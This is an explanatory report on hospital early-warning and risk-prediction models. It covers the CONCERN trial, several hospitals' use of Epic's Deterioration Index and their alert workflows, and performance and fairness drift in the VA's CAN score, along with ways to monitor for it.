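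Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomized hospital units instead of individual patients in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 units in two US health systems, and 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the system, compared with 0.95% on the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The full results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. AMIA, a professional association for health informatics, reports that with the system, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and patients went home more than half a day sooner on average.

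CONCERN uses different information from the models at Kaiser and St. Michael's. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that it uses how often and when nurses assess a patient. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are uneasy about, and the model turns that pattern into an hourly score, which clinicians see as green, yellow or red, according to Peter Liu's summary for JournalFeed. A nurse may therefore learn little from the score that she doesn't already suspect, and its value would be in getting the rest of the team to act on her concern.

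This makes the trial good evidence that a warning system can reduce deaths, but weaker evidence about systems that rely mainly on vital signs and blood tests, which NEJM Journal Watch says have had mixed results. It also creates an unusual risk of drift, because hospitals are trying to reduce the time nurses spend on records, and AMIA campaigns for this. If nurses record fewer extra checks, CONCERN could underestimate the risk of patients the nurses are worried about, so a hospital that simplifies its charting would need to retest the model.

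*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) was a trial of a different kind of model, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned physicians when the risk was high. The trial met its primary outcome. An electrocardiogram doesn't depend on whether a nurse is worried, so this result is some evidence that a warning can help even when it doesn't rely on staff having already noticed a problem.

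## Epic's Deterioration Index: one score, several workflows

Kaiser and St. Michael's each had the staff to build their own model. Hundreds of other hospitals use the Deterioration Index, which Epic has offered with its record software since 2017. Stanford, RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey and the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota all chose it but sent its warnings to different people. Their results help show how much depends on the score and how much on what staff do about it.

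Every 15 minutes, the index gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, using 31 items in the record that include vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Epic trained it to predict death within 38 hours or an escalation of care within 12 hours, meaning a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response or resuscitation team. The model is an ordinal logistic regression, which handles outcomes ranked by severity. In the usual form of this method, each level of severity has its own starting point, but all levels share the same weights:

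ln(odds of an outcome at least as bad as k) = αₖ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

Epic's Deterioration Index uses a single score to predict whether a patient's care will be escalated or the patient will die. Escalation depends partly on what staff decide to do. Epic had not published the model's parameters or training procedures when the University of Michigan tested it for *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021).

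### Two ways to calculate the AUC

The University of Minnesota's health system ran the index silently at eight hospitals from January to May 2021. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million scores from 13,737 patients and calculated two AUCs. The per-stay AUC measured how well each patient's highest score predicted deterioration at any time afterwards, and the per-score AUC measured how well each score predicted deterioration within 12 hours.

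| Method | Epic's AUC | AUC at the eight hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Per stay | 0.801 | 0.685 |
| Per score | 0.710 | 0.759 |

Epic originally reported the per-stay figure. In late 2022 it switched to the per-score method, which it considered closer to what clinicians experience. Minnesota's 0.759 was below Epic's old figure but above the new one, so a hospital could conclude that the index did worse or better than promised, depending on which figure it used. The outcomes also differed. Minnesota's records did not include calls to the rapid response team, so the researchers counted mechanical ventilation instead.

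Patel and colleagues pooled seven other studies of the Deterioration Index and found an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 they calculated from Epic's own tests. Epic's End of Life Care Index fell much further below the company's figures. But results for the Deterioration Index ranged from 0.63 among 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one hospital in Connecticut, and the review did not include the Minnesota study.

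In Minnesota, a threshold of 37 caught half of the scores recorded in the 12 hours before a deterioration, but only 2.1% of the scores above it were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours. Raising the threshold to 68 increased that share to 10%, but it then caught only 7.9% of the scores that preceded a deterioration. These figures make the index look worse than it would in use on a ward, because a patient whose score stays high all day without deteriorating counts as 96 false alarms. If a hospital sent one alert when the score first crossed the threshold, the same patient would count as one false alarm.

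Byrd and colleagues also read the charts of 50 patients who had deteriorated. They judged 39 of 43 events either unlikely to have been preventable or clearly not preventable, and found none that were clearly preventable. Most of these patients were already known to be critically ill or had gone to intensive care for closer monitoring, so their doctors might have learned little from an alert. The sample was small, but reading charts can show whether staff already knew what a model correctly predicted, which AUC does not measure.

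The index's sensitivity for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was 0.64 times its sensitivity for white patients, although only 33 stays in the first group involved a deterioration. Byrd and colleagues suggest that differences in care could explain the gap, for example if their hospitals sent white patients to intensive care sooner. But that would seem to lower the index's measured sensitivity for white patients, because more of them would have been transferred while they were less ill and their scores were still low.

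### Against a score that nurses can add up

A nurse can work out the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) from a patient's vital signs without a computer. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with Epic's index and other scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven Health hospitals. The study counted death on a ward or a transfer from the ward to intensive care as deterioration. The AUC was 0.829 for NEWS and 0.808 for Epic's index. A machine learning model called eCART had the highest AUC, 0.895.

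The researchers then chose thresholds for the other scores to match two standard NEWS thresholds. The fourth column shows the share of flagged stays in which the patient deteriorated, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Score and threshold | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught | Flagged stays with a deterioration | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 115,301 | 84% | 12% | 31 hours |
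| Epic, 41 | 121,471 | 82% | 11% | 31 hours |
| eCART, 94 | 73,761 | 84% | 19% | 22 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 51,491 | 67% | 22% | 8 hours |
| Epic, 54 | 37,996 | 54% | 24% | 1 hour |
| eCART, 97 | 46,682 | 76% | 27% | 11 hours |

The median warning of one hour from Epic's index mostly reflects the patients it missed. Edelson and colleagues counted a missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. At a threshold of 54, the index missed 46% of deteriorations, so the median patient was one it had flagged only shortly before deterioration. At the lower thresholds, where the index and NEWS caught similar numbers of patients, both gave a median warning of 31 hours.

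NEWS also looks much better when the researchers count individual scores rather than patients. At the lower thresholds, 9.5% of high NEWS scores came within 24 hours of a deterioration, compared with 6.3% of high Epic scores. But the two systems flagged similar numbers of patients, and similar shares of those patients deteriorated. Epic's scores were above the threshold 8.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for NEWS, which suggests that Epic's scores stayed high for longer. That would be a nuisance on a screen that staff check all day, but would matter less if the software sent only one alert.

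Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from a patent on eCART, and Edelson has a stake in AgileMD, the company that markets it. They have no financial interest in NEWS, though they could still benefit if a competitor looked weak. They acknowledge that Epic's index appeared to beat NEWS in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team as deteriorations. If staff there called the team because of a high Epic score, those calls would have counted as correct predictions.

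*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger study, which tested a different machine learning model on more than two million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals. The model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, it identified 78 more per 10,000. Staff should already be watching those patients closely, so the more complex model might help them decide whom to see first.

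### Stanford: a joint review by the nurse and the doctor

In 2021, Stanford introduced alerts from the index on four general medicine units. The protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, treats the model, the alert and the staff's response as one system. Nurses spend most of the day on one unit, with a computer on wheels, while doctors move between units and read records on mobile devices, so a nurse and doctor caring for the same patient could easily have different ideas of how she was doing.

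When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted both of them. They were supposed to hold a short structured meeting, work through a checklist of possible causes, and consider preventive steps, but the hospital did not require any particular action. Stanford had chosen 65 after testing how well the index predicted events 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of its own patients. At that threshold, sensitivity and positive predictive value were both about 20%.

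#### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

The protocol planned a stepped-wedge study on six units, but *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used a regression discontinuity design. A patient whose highest score is 64 is probably about as ill as one whose highest score is 66, and small errors in measuring blood pressure could decide which side of the alert threshold of 65 each one falls on. But only the second patient's nurse and doctor get an alert. If outcomes change suddenly at 65, the alert is the likely cause.

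The researchers fitted one line to patients below the threshold and another to patients above it, giving more weight to those closest to it:

chance of the outcome = a + b(S − 65) + cA + dA(S − 65)

S is the patient's highest score, and A is 1 if it reached 65 and 0 otherwise. The number c is the gap between the two lines at 65, which estimates the effect of the alert. The method fails if staff can adjust scores to avoid or trigger alerts, or if something else changes at the same threshold. Gallo and colleagues found no suspicious clustering of scores around 65 and no sudden change in age or other illnesses. They also ran the same analysis on patients from before the launch or from other units, whose scores nobody had seen, and found no significant gap.

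The study covered 9,938 patients, but only the 963 whose highest scores were within seven points of 65 entered the main analysis.

| Outcome | Estimated change at the threshold, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Any of these or death in hospital | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |
| Intensive care transfer | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
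| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |

Only the first row, the main outcome, is statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers included patients more than about nine points from the threshold. The estimate also applies only to patients who score close to 65. Gallo and colleagues point out that staff may notice patients with much higher scores without an alert, and that patients with much lower scores may have little to gain from one.

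#### When a call for help counts as a bad outcome

The main outcome included calls to the rapid response team, and staff decide whether to call. After an alert, the patient's own nurse and doctor were already discussing her. They might have treated her early enough to make a call unnecessary, or they might have felt less need for outside help even though she was just as ill. Either would have lowered the number of calls, but only the early treatment would have helped her.

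Intensive care transfers are also partly a matter of judgement, but they are a bigger commitment than a visit from a team, so the estimated fall in transfers gives some reason to think the benefit went beyond fewer calls. The estimated effect on deaths is close to zero, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm. Stanford's study is therefore reasonable evidence that the alert and meeting changed patients' care, but very weak evidence about survival.

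### RWJBarnabas: a text to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas wanted more calls to its rapid response teams. It began piloting the index at its main academic hospital in May 2023 and expanded it systemwide in March 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A committee decided to alert the teams directly, to avoid delays and spare bedside nurses and attending doctors extra work. When a patient's score reaches 60, team members get a text message giving the main reason for the score.

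The committee adjusted the alerts before the pilot began because they had been too sensitive. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software now withholds the message if a patient is receiving comfort care or intensive care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

The health system published its results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, and RWJBarnabas Health (2026) gives the main figures:

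| Measure among high-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. The raw percentages imply a fall of about 24%, so adjustment removed roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The extra activations at RWJBarnabas are a sign that the programme worked as intended, though they would have counted as a worse result under Stanford's main outcome.

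#### Could the extra visits explain the fall in deaths?

Activations rose by 12.2 percentage points and deaths fell by 4.5 points. If the additional activations alone caused the fall in deaths, more than one in three of them would have had to save a life. Using the adjusted odds lowers this to about one in four, which still seems implausibly high. Some of the benefit could have come from teams getting sooner to patients they would have seen anyway, but other changes probably also contributed.

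*RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) describes many other changes, including a sepsis alert, standard sepsis treatment orders, reviews of deaths, and efforts to ensure that intensive care units had enough staff and beds. The 20% fall in mortality covers the two years to June 2024. The index ran across the whole system for only about three months of that time, so most of the fall probably had other causes. The *NEJM AI* study's before-and-after design can't separate those causes from the effect of the alerts.

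The response teams also changed. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), Andy Anderson, the system's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, said that introducing the index had shown the need to standardize the teams and have a full one available at all hours. The alerts might help less at a hospital that already had such teams, and very little at one that bought the index without creating them.

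RWJBarnabas Health attributes the lower death rate to staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the teams. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

The next version will look for scores that are rising quickly, even those still below 60. *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* (2025) provides some support for this. Among patients who died within 48 hours, the average score had risen by about 19 points over the previous day, compared with about 13 among those who survived. These patients were already in intensive care, so the result may not apply to ordinary wards.

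### Mayo: nurses who pass on the warning

In a pilot at the Mayo Clinic, nurses and doctors added the index to their screens, where scores above 60 appeared in red. Nurses were supposed to tell a doctor or advanced practice provider about each new red score, and the patient then got an assessment. The hospital already had a similar routine for the Modified Early Warning Score, which uses five bedside measurements. Meehan, Core and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Implementation of an AI Early Warning System Algorithm*, report that 87 of 2,206 stays involved death, cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care or an evaluation by the rapid response team. The threshold of 60 caught about 52 of them, with a positive predictive value of 17.6%.

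These figures may overstate how well the index predicts deterioration, because a red score could itself lead to a rapid response evaluation, which then counted as a correct prediction. The pilot did not test whether patients did better.

In a survey afterwards, 59% of 44 nurses said the index had not helped with care, compared with 19% of 47 doctors and other providers. The nurses preferred the older score, even though it had done much worse than the index in Mayo's tests on past records (an AUC of 0.69 for death, against 0.89). The survey results don't show why the groups differed, but the routine gave nurses most of the extra work. They had to notice each red score and pass on a warning that was wrong more than four times out of five, while doctors heard about a patient only after a nurse alerted them.

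Staff who disliked the index complained that they could not see how it reached a score. A nurse can explain a high Modified Early Warning Score to a doctor by pointing to the pulse or breathing rate, but she can't do that as easily with a regression on 31 inputs unless the software shows which ones raised the score, as the text messages at RWJBarnabas partly do. These staff also said that some chronically ill patients had high scores all the time, while others who were visibly getting worse had low ones. The constantly high scores fit the Yale data, in which Epic's scores seemed to stay above the threshold for longer.

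### Who should get the alert?

| Hospital | Threshold | First to be alerted | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 65 | The patient's nurse and doctor together | Joint review with a checklist |
| RWJBarnabas | 60 | Rapid response team | Bedside assessment |
| Mayo | Above 60 | Nurse, who tells a doctor or other provider | Assessment of the patient |

The patient's own nurse and doctor know whether a high score is normal for her, and can dismiss a false alarm quickly. But they also have other patients, and if they have already missed signs of trouble, they may dismiss the alert too. A rapid response team brings a second opinion and critical care skills, but it has to learn about the patient on arrival. It also costs more, especially if every false alarm brings the team to the bedside. Kaiser's remote nurses reduce that cost by reading the chart before anyone goes to the ward.

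A high threshold misses most patients who will deteriorate, no matter who receives the alerts. Edelson and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 65 would have caught only 30% of deteriorations at Yale's hospitals. Lowering it to 41 would have caught 82% but flagged a third of all stays. A single nurse reviewing charts could perhaps handle that many alerts, but a team that has to visit every flagged patient probably could not. A hospital therefore needs to choose the threshold and the recipient together.

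### How much credit does the score deserve?

Stanford's result provides little evidence about whether the index picks the right patients. The study compared people with nearly the same score, so its estimate would be valid even if the index ranked patients badly. It shows what happened when a nurse and doctor stopped to review a patient, and Gallo and colleagues say they did not test the score in isolation. RWJBarnabas introduced the alerts together with better-organized teams, so that study cannot isolate the score's effect either.

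A health system could measure what Epic's index adds by randomly assigning some wards to the index and others to an automated NEWS. Every ward would have the same response team, and the two scores would use thresholds that produce the same number of alerts. If deaths were similar, the simpler score would be good enough. The health system could also use the index everywhere and randomly vary whether alerts go to the bedside staff or the rapid response team. The CONCERN trial has shown that randomizing whole units is feasible.

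The Yale figures suggest that the second trial would be more useful. At the lower thresholds, NEWS caught 370 more of the 16,693 deteriorations than Epic's index did (about 2%), with slightly fewer flags. A trial would have to be enormous to show whether a gap that small affects survival. Who responds to a flag could matter much more, and hospitals that already run the index could test that without buying another model.

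## Veterans Health Administration: drift in a national risk score

Most of the studies described so far covered only a year or two of a model's use. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to US military veterans, introduced its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score in 2013, and researchers later compared five years of its predictions with patients' outcomes. Veterans flagged by CAN at the end of that period were less likely to be admitted to hospital or die than those flagged at the start, although the model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

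CAN consists of six logistic regressions that estimate the chance of hospitalization, death, or either, within 90 days or a year. The VA runs them every week for more than five million veterans in primary care. The inputs include vital signs, illnesses, blood tests, medicines and earlier use of VA services (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*). Primary care teams use the scores to find patients who may need more support, and managers use them to decide where to put services.

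The software ranks veterans by estimated risk and gives each a percentile from 0 to 99. A score of 90 means a veteran's risk is higher than that of about 90% of the others, not that the veteran has a 90% chance of admission or death. In *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations*, a score of 80 corresponds to a 13.6% chance of admission and a 4.1% chance of death within a year. Many veterans with high scores have no life-threatening illness and score highly because of serious mental illness or frequent admissions.

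### Five years of predictions

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, analysed 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. They recalculated the scores for every year with the version of the model that the VA had trained on 2016 records and put into use in January 2019. They then took each veteran's last score of the year, from December 2016 to December 2020, and checked whether the veteran was hospitalized or died within 90 days. They counted veterans with a score of 90 or more as high-risk, as several VA programmes do.

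The sensitivities below, and the positive predictive values for 2017 and 2018, come from the study's classification counts.

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Actual outcome rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 50% | 15.7% |
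| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 48% | 14.3% |

The model showed no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By 2020, its positive predictive value had fallen by four percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the model produced 18,288 more false positives than it would have at the 2016 false-positive rate.

Because CAN always flags the top tenth of veterans, its positive predictive value depends on only two other numbers:

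positive predictive value = sensitivity × outcome rate ÷ 0.10

In 2016 the positive predictive value was about 18.2%, which is the sensitivity (48.4%) times the outcome rate (3.76%), divided by the share of patients flagged (0.10). If the sensitivity had stayed the same while the outcome rate fell to 2.97%, the positive predictive value would have been 14.4%. The actual figure was 14.3%, so the lower outcome rate explains nearly all of the fall. It also explains most of the extra false positives. The list always has about 550,000 veterans, so when fewer of them are admitted or die, more are false positives.

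#### Was it the pandemic?

The timing of the drift only partly supports Kolla and colleagues, who associate it mainly with COVID-19. About two thirds of the fall in positive predictive value came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90-day outcome period for the December 2019 scores ended in late March 2020, so the pandemic disrupted US hospitals for only about the last two of its 13 weeks. The outcome rate fell by about 20%, but it would have fallen by only roughly 15% even if the VA had admitted nobody and nobody had died in those two weeks.

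Something else probably contributed. This is easy to miss because the study reports two periods, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, and the largest change happened between them. Kolla and colleagues list better data, new diagnostic criteria and a different mix of patients as general reasons why outcome rates change. Care prompted by the score may also have kept some veterans out of hospital, which would make correct predictions look wrong.

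### Three kinds of shift

A model's inputs can shift, for example when a clinic starts seeing healthier patients. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that patients with the same test results and illnesses face a different risk than before. A shift in the outcome rate always comes from at least one of these two changes. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that several kinds of shift can happen together.

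A hypothetical group of 1,000 veterans shows how to tell them apart. At first, 100 of them have a 20% risk and the rest have a 2% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. The outcome rate can then fall to about 3% in two ways:

| | At first | Fewer high-risk veterans | Same veterans, lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk veterans | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Their actual risk | 20% | 20% | 16% |
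| Everyone else's actual risk | 2% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Outcome rate | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Average predicted risk | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Sensitivity in the top tenth | 53% | 42% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value in the top tenth | 20% | 13% | 16% |

When there are fewer high-risk veterans, the model's predictions stay accurate, but its list includes more people at low risk. The same people stay on the list if everyone's risk falls, but the model then overestimates each person's risk by a quarter.

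The VA's figures look much more like the last column. Sensitivity held steady, and by 2020 the average prediction was about a quarter too high. Between the 2018 and 2020 scores, the outcome rate fell by 0.9 percentage points, but the average prediction fell by only about 0.2. Because the model's weights were fixed, changes in its inputs can explain only about 0.2 points of the fall in the outcome rate. The rest must come from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or from a factor the model doesn't include. Kolla and colleagues did not measure changes in that relation, but they acknowledge that these could cause drift.

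In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) built 269 models to predict death after surgery, using 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019 at a Munich hospital. The models' average AUC fell from 0.92 in early 2020 to 0.87 in the first wave of the pandemic. A change in the death rate could not have caused this fall, because the rate was about 1% in both periods. Many inputs had shifted, however, including patients' age and the number of consultations before surgery.

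However, the Munich result is less certain than its P values suggest. The researchers compared the models' average performance before and during the pandemic, but they tested all the models on the same 2,251 pandemic patients, only 22 of whom died. Testing more models on the same patients does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few deaths.

### Why removing inputs did not help

Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs whose distribution had changed by at least a tenth of a standard deviation. These included office visits, telehealth, hospital stays, blood pressure and blood tests such as albumin. Diagnoses and medicines changed little. The researchers then retrained the model on the 2016 records, first without any of the inputs they had associated with drift, and then leaving out one type at a time. None of the performance measures drifted less.

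The study's abstract nonetheless calls these types of input "significant contributors to drift". Removing them failed to correct the drift, which is fairly strong evidence against that claim, at least for positive predictive value. With an outcome rate of 2.97%, a model that flags the highest-risk tenth of patients needs a sensitivity of about 62% to match CAN's positive predictive value in 2016. Removing inputs that have become unreliable might improve the ranking a little, but it can't restore the missing admissions and deaths.

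Retraining on newer records has the same limit. Kolla and colleagues retrained the full model on 2018 and 2019 data for comparison, but the main text of their article does not report the results. A model trained on records with the lower outcome rate should predict more realistic probabilities, but it would still need the 62% sensitivity to restore the old positive predictive value. Reaching that sensitivity would take a far better model, however recent its data. In Munich, training only on the last six months before the pandemic also did not prevent the loss of performance.

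The alternative to retraining is recalibration, which adjusts the model's predictions and leaves its inputs and their weights alone. A common form is:

new ln(odds) = a + b × old ln(odds)

The simplest version, an intercept correction, keeps b at 1 and changes only a. For a fall in the outcome rate like the VA's, a would be about −0.24, which lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 16.4%. The correction lowers every veteran's predicted risk but does not change their ranking, so the same veterans would score 90 or more. Recalibration could therefore help a doctor who reads the probability, which the VA also reports, according to The Hospitalist, but it would not affect a programme that uses the percentile.

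### What a percentile threshold hides

Penn's model used a fixed level of risk, so the number of patients it flagged fell visibly during the pandemic. CAN flags the same number of veterans even if their overall level of risk changes. If admissions and deaths halved, the VA would still flag about 550,000 people. This is convenient for a programme with a fixed number of places, but a score of 90 corresponds to a different risk each year, and clinicians cannot detect the change from the score alone.

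The VA also uses the high-risk group to measure the quality of its care. Kolla and colleagues adapted one such measure, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. That share was 2.9% for the 2018 scores, 2.6% for 2019 and 2.8% for 2020. Over the same period, the share of those visits that went to false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author, warns that a stable measure could mislead policymakers into thinking that care is stable when the algorithm is misidentifying patients. However, the study's figures show that the VA treated flagged veterans much as before, whether or not they went on to be admitted or die. Among those who did, about 6.1% had a palliative care visit in 2018 and 6.0% in 2020. Among those who did not, the false positives, the rate was 2.2% in both years.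 The share of visits going to false positives rose mainly because there were more false positives.

The measure could still mislead in the other direction, by falling when doctors have changed nothing. Veterans who are about to be admitted or die are more likely to get palliative care, so the measure falls when fewer of them are on the list. A manager might then criticize a hospital for a decline that came from a lower admission rate.

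"False positive" also poorly describes somebody who needed palliative care but got through the next 90 days without a hospital stay. Parikh accepts that palliative care can help people who are not close to death. A measure based on CAN's separate predictions of death would fit the purpose better than one based on a score that mostly predicts admissions.

### Fairness can drift too

CAN doesn't use race as an input, but it seems to underestimate the risk for Black veterans. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* describes an audit of 4.3 million veterans seen in 2016. Black veterans had lower scores on average, and the model missed a larger share of those who went on to have the outcome. Among veterans of the same age, the difference in scores disappeared. List and colleagues explain that age has the most influence on CAN's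 predictions of death within a year, and that Black veterans die younger on average. The Pennsylvania team tried reweighting the data and fitting separate models by race, but neither removed the gap in missed cases.

That audit measured the gap at one point in time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied whether such gaps change over time, using 1,739,666 operations at VA hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained random forests on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tested the models every quarter for almost ten years, comparing women with men and Black patients with white patients. The researchers built the models for the study, following the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator, and the VA did not use them in care.

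The researchers ran two versions of each model, leaving one unchanged and recalibrating the other whenever its calibration across all patients got worse. The table shows how the difference in accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, changed.

| Outcome | AUC in 2013 | Recalibrations | Women's accuracy minus men's, 2013 | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
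| Death | 0.88 | 2 | 12.5 points | Grew | Grew less |
| Readmission | 0.76 | 6 | 9.6 points | Grew | Returned to near its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia | 0.85 | 4 | 9.0 points | Grew | Grew about as much |

The models were more accurate for women than for men, but they missed a larger share of the women who became ill. In 2013, sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. Women had fewer complications, and a model can score well on accuracy by correctly leaving healthy patients unflagged. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the models favoured women.

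The pneumonia model's accuracy fell over time for both Black and white patients, but more for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups, but the new gap remained. The readmission model's accuracy also fell over time, but the gap between Black and white patients stayed about the same.

#### When an update widens a gap

Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating the model improved calibration more for men, so in later years the gap was larger than it would have been without updates. Judged by that gap, the usual measure of fairness, updating made the model less fair even though it improved the predictions. An auditor therefore needs to see each group's performance as well as the difference between them.

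A single correction was fitted to all patients, and men had 91% of the operations, so it mostly reflected how the model had drifted for men. If women's risks have changed by a different amount, the correction may be too large or too small for them.

Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy and calibration but pushed its sensitivity below the 2013 level. Readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%, so recalibration presumably lowered many patients' predicted risks. The researchers kept the threshold at 8.8%, and some patients who were later readmitted would have dropped below it. A hospital that recalibrates a model with a fixed threshold should check the threshold at the same time.

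Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without adjusting for the number of comparisons, though they used a stricter significance level than usual (P < .01). Women had only about 3,700 operations per quarter, and fewer than 1% of these ended in death, so each quarterly figure for women is based on a few dozen deaths at most. All the updates were recalibrations, so the study can't show whether retraining, or a separate correction for each group, would have done better.

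### What to monitor

The VA's experience suggests that no single measure is enough. Some of the usual ones would have missed the drift altogether:

| Measure | When the VA could know | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of veterans flagged | At once | Nothing, because it is always 10% |
| Average predicted risk | At once | Little change |
| Inputs such as visits and blood tests | At once | Large changes, mostly between 2019 and 2020 |
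| AUC | After 90 days | Little change |
| Overall accuracy | After 90 days | 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020 |
| Predicted against actual outcomes | After 90 days | Risk overestimated by a quarter from the December 2019 scores |
| Positive predictive value | After 90 days | A fall from 18.4% to 15.7% in one year |

Accuracy stayed the same because the model made more false positives and fewer false negatives, and the two changes cancelled out. A monitoring plan also needs to track sensitivity and calibration separately for each group of patients, over periods long enough to include a useful number of outcomes.

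Software can do much of this checking. Davis and colleagues used a calibration curve that adjusts as each new outcome arrives, together with a detector that compares recent errors with older ones. If the errors grow, the detector raises an alarm and selects a stretch of recent records for updating the model. A statistical test then determines the mildest correction that works, which may be no correction at all.

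This method requires waiting for outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried to avoid the wait. They used a model that predicts death within two weeks and the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their software compared the model's outputs for patients from the past 14 days with those for earlier patients. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, and others when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. With those changes, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Updating the model when the software detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

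Methods like this can only detect changes that show up in the data before the outcomes are known. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes another such method, which estimates calibration from summaries such as patients' average risk score. At the VA, the average prediction was 3.9% for both the 2018 and 2019 scores while the outcome rate fell by a fifth, so a check based on that average would have found nothing wrong. As at Stanford, somebody still has to compare predictions with outcomes once they are known.

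#### From an alarm to a diagnosis

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not how the hospital should respond. A fall in positive predictive value could mean that the model has got worse at ranking patients, that fewer patients are becoming ill, or that staff are recording admissions differently. Each cause needs a different response. If the cause is a recording error, retraining the model would build that error into the new version.

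Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, propose a way to narrow down the cause. Their method starts by dividing the change in a model's average error into two parts:

change in error = effect of having different patients + effect of different outcomes among similar patients

It then tests whether either part has caused a large loss of performance in any sizeable group of patients, even if the overall figures look fine. For example, a readmission model might be 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, but the difference could be much larger for some patients. If the method finds such a group, it looks for a few inputs that could explain the loss, and an expert checks whether they are the real cause. The hospital has to decide beforehand how large the group and the loss must be to count, because staff will start to ignore alarms if they get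 them for trivial changes.

For the VA, the diagnosis would have pointed to a fall in outcome rates, with the model still ranking veterans by risk as well as before. It would have been sensible to recalibrate the probabilities and reconsider how many veterans to flag. Parikh recommends that health systems decide in advance when they will recalibrate or suspend a model, and that they pause quality measures based on it during a disruption such as the pandemic. Some hospitals have had to decide quickly. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that was switched off for a time because its alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic.

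## Liver transplants in the UK: when predicted survival decides who is treated

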